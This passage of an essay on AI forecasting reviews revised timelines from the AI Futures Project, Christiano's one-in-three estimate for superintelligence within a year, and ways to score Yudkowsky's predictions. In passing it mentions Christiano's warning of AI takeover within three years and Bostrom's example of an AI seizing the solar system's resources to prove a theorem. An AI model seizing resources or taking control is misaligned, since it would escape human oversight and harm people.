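Kokotajlo moved to later dates because events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland also cited corrections to the first model and a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The new model that the group released in December 2025 pushed the dates back further. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The group objected that the newspaper had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output using Lifland's median inputs. The objection to the method was fair, but the reported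 delay was about the right size, since comparing medians properly gives about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. Other newspapers made a worse mistake by implying that the group had been confident of 2027.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" back from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had changed two important inputs. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder needed an 80% time horizon of one year of work instead of three.

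A simplified calculation shows how much these changes matter. Suppose the best model's 80% horizon is one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

1. Reaching three years' work takes log2(6,000) ≈ 12.6 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 69 months.
2. If each doubling takes 4 months, the same growth takes 50 months.
3. Reaching one year's work takes log2(2,000) ≈ 11 doublings, or 44 months.

The date moves by about two years. Most of the change comes from the doubling time, for which METR had new data. The rest comes from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo justified by how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. (His actual dates are earlier than these because his model lets growth accelerate.)

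The uncertain requirement was one reason the group added a different method in August. Lifland and colleagues estimated "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

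| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo thinks METR's figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. But the 20-month difference between the last two rows comes entirely from uncertainty about how much AI was helping programmers at the time of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a similar weakness, because it depended more on her growth rates than on her estimates of the brain.

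The group's median forecasts moved by years within months, even though METR's trend held up, rising at least as fast as expected. The instability came mainly from estimating the trend's latest slope and deciding what level on it would be enough to transform AI research. It is reasonable to change a forecast when evidence arrives, and the group had always published wide ranges. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

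### Christiano's one chance in three

Early in 2022, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. In November 2026, in the interview with Patel, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said the most obvious flaw in his past predictions was expecting AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

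Two recent developments had changed Christiano's mind most: how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic, which he took as consistent with a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress. In his Hinton Lectures that month, he argued that AI will soon start to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. He also warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. He said he had no quantitative model or reference class for that risk, so any number would be an opinion.

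He used to forecast very differently. In 2021 he said he would predict AI's effects by looking at how well things worked and how fast they were improving. The new forecast relies on a recent change in the rate of progress and a comparison with one other field. Parts of AI research lack the automatic checking that helped in mathematics, and the METR evidence covers only one company. A probability of a third allows for those doubts, but it is a judgement about a feedback loop and does not follow from any long trend.

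However, Christiano had described this mechanism to Yudkowsky five years earlier, in 2021. He said that the line of research leading to general AI would be "mediocre before it is great", and that the mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, above all AI research. He expected this speedup to begin years before superintelligence. He also predicted that whatever led to transformative AI would attract far more work than language models did in 2021. He was right on both points. Language models have since drawn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and METR reports that AI is speeding up their development well before it can replace the researchers.

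He has given up the slow timetable. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, so if superintelligence arrived by November 2027, AI would have been noticeably speeding up research for only about two years before it. That would barely fit his 2021 claim, and the takeoff would probably fail his own test of a gradual one, though he could still be right about its causes.

Christiano's new forecast is easier to score than most. If superintelligence arrives in the year the forecast covers, he scores log2(33/5) ≈ 2.7 bits more than a sceptic who gave it a 5% chance. If it doesn't, the sceptic scores about half a bit more. Neither gains anything if developers slow down, as Christiano urges, because his forecast applies only if they don't.

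### Testing a forecaster who gives no dates

Yudkowsky generally declines to say when superhuman AI will arrive. He told Christiano that the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. The two looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. His view still makes some outcomes less likely than others, so it can be tested in three ways.

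Because Yudkowsky spreads his probabilities more widely, he should gain credit whenever something surprising happens and lose a little each time nothing does. Christiano insisted on this in 2021, complaining that isolated surprises prove little unless someone also counts all the cases where progress was boring. On the two cases they scored, Yudkowsky gained a bit for the olympiad and lost a point for EfficientZero, which is far too short a record to choose between them.

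Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue that general AI might attract little investment until shortly before it took over, because specialised systems would be better at every profitable task. Similarly, an investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have copied falcons and ignored early humans, whose intelligence let them outrun a cheetah only once they could build vehicles. Yudkowsky said only that his model permitted such a lack of investment, not that it was the most likely outcome. Instead, companies have invested heavily in general-purpose language models that are still worse than human experts at many jobs. That doesn't rule out a later jump, but it removes one reason to expect a jump that nobody foresees.

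Yudkowsky has been more willing to name warning signs than dates. After Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The best-known precedent is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not predicting that only a dangerous machine could find the proof, and Claude found one without seizing any resources. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding. Without a statement of what should follow the proof, and how soon, the proof can't count for or against Yudkowsky's theory.

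The order of events may resolve more of the disagreement. Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano offered to bet on a version of this, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so any winnings before then would come when he had almost no time left to spend them.
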